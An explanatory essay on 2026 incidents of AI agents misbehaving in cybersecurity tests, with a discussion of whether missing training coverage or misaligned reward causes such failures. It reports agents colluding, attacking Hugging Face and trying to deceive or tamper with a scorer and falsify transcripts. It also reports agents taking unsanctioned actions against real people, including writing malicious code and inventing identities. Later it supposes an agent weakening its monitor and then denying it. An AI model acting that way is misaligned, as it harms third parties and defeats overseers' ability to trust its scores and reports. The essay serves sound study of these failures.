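In July 2026, agents taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The evaluation organization METR examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

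Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given these tasks. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the targets. But they expected the automated scorer to reject flags obtained that way, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

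*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task. METR believes OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat.

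These motives suggest that the agents had learned to pursue a passing score. Their attempts to falsify transcripts fit this, since they said they aimed to fool the scorer, not people. They also seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning, which METR suggests they may have learned in reinforcement learning, because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning. METR also considers other sources possible, such as the published description of the benchmark.

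Some of the behavior fits less well. Several agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. But some of them had already seen a flag they thought would disqualify them, so by their own reasoning they had little to lose.

The situation was unusual, but METR notes, citing an OpenAI presentation, that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behavior, so we don't know whether agents earned more reward by using the boards. METR has called for independent investigators to examine whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced such misbehavior (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

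### Tests with safeguards off

The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behavior in its own tests. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a person to approve it.

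To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and given the agents internet access, so the agents did not break out of a sandbox. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not explicitly told them what they must not do online. Some prompts were also misconfigured, but impossible tasks cannot explain every violation. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents exceeded their instructions in some runs even though they could have completed the task as intended.

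With the filters off, the tests show more of what the models themselves had learned to do. But the rate of about 8% of runs is not an estimate of how often they would cause harm in ordinary use, where filters could block some actions and most tasks do not involve hacking.

### Missing coverage or the wrong reward

An agent may break a rule because training never included a similar situation or because training rewarded breaking such rules, and these two causes need different fixes.

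Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 if an automated scorer passes its work and 0 otherwise. On an impossible task, it can report the problem, which earns 0, or try to cheat, which works 2% of the time. If it tries to cheat on ten impossible tasks during training, there is only an 18% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If it tries on 500, about ten attempts succeed. Policy gradient makes cheating more likely after each success, so adding more of these tasks makes the agent cheat more.

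If an honest report earned 0.5 instead, it would earn far more than cheating, which averages 0.02. Extra impossible tasks would then give the agent more chances to learn to report the problem. Shen's workflow experiment showed the same dependence on reward.

Goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun, is an intermediate case, because new training levels could correct it without any change to the reward.

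The two explanations also predict different behavior. If an agent errs because a situation is unfamiliar, training on similar situations with the same reward should help, and there is no particular reason for its errors to raise its score. If it has learned to seek reward, it should break rules mainly where that increases its reward, even in familiar situations. The attack on Hugging Face fits reward seeking better. The improvement OpenAI got from training its model to remember instructions fits unfamiliarity, as does the gap Anthropic identified in Claude's safety training.

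Both causes can contribute to the same failure. An agent might rarely have seen an impossible task in training and also have learned that only passing the scorer matters. Adding impossible tasks without changing the reward would then make such tasks familiar but reinforce the cheating.

Some failures would be hard to classify even with a full record of the agent's actions. For example, an agent might treat a routine instruction as permission to weaken the system that monitors it, then falsely deny having done so.

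The agent may have had too little training on the limits of what an ordinary instruction permits, or training may have rewarded it for removing obstacles to finishing a task. Its false denial seems to be evidence against a simple misunderstanding, though a language model can also be wrong about its own earlier actions. To distinguish between these explanations, the developer could train copies of the same model on more instructions of this kind, some with the original reward and some with a penalty for weakening the monitoring. If the copies trained with the original reward got worse, missing coverage could not be the whole explanation.

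### Limits of field records

Outsiders cannot check what these systems were trained on. Waymo's filings describe faults and remedies but not datasets, and OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could redact nonpublic information. A claim that a situation was missing from training therefore usually depends on what the developer says or on inference from the system's behavior.

Published records also consist mostly of failures. They rarely include how often a system met the same situation and behaved well, although AISI did report its total number of runs. The number of recorded failures also depends on the detection method. The Austin district found the violations with cameras mounted on its buses (Education Week, 2026), and a district without such cameras could have had as many violations and recorded few of them.

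Developers respond to a dangerous failure by changing several things at once. Waymo changed how its software ranked two aims, made other improvements around school buses and later collected data on the buses' lights. OpenAI changed its model's training, evaluations and monitoring before restoring access. This is sensible when people could get hurt, but when a failure stops, the record seldom shows which change stopped it.
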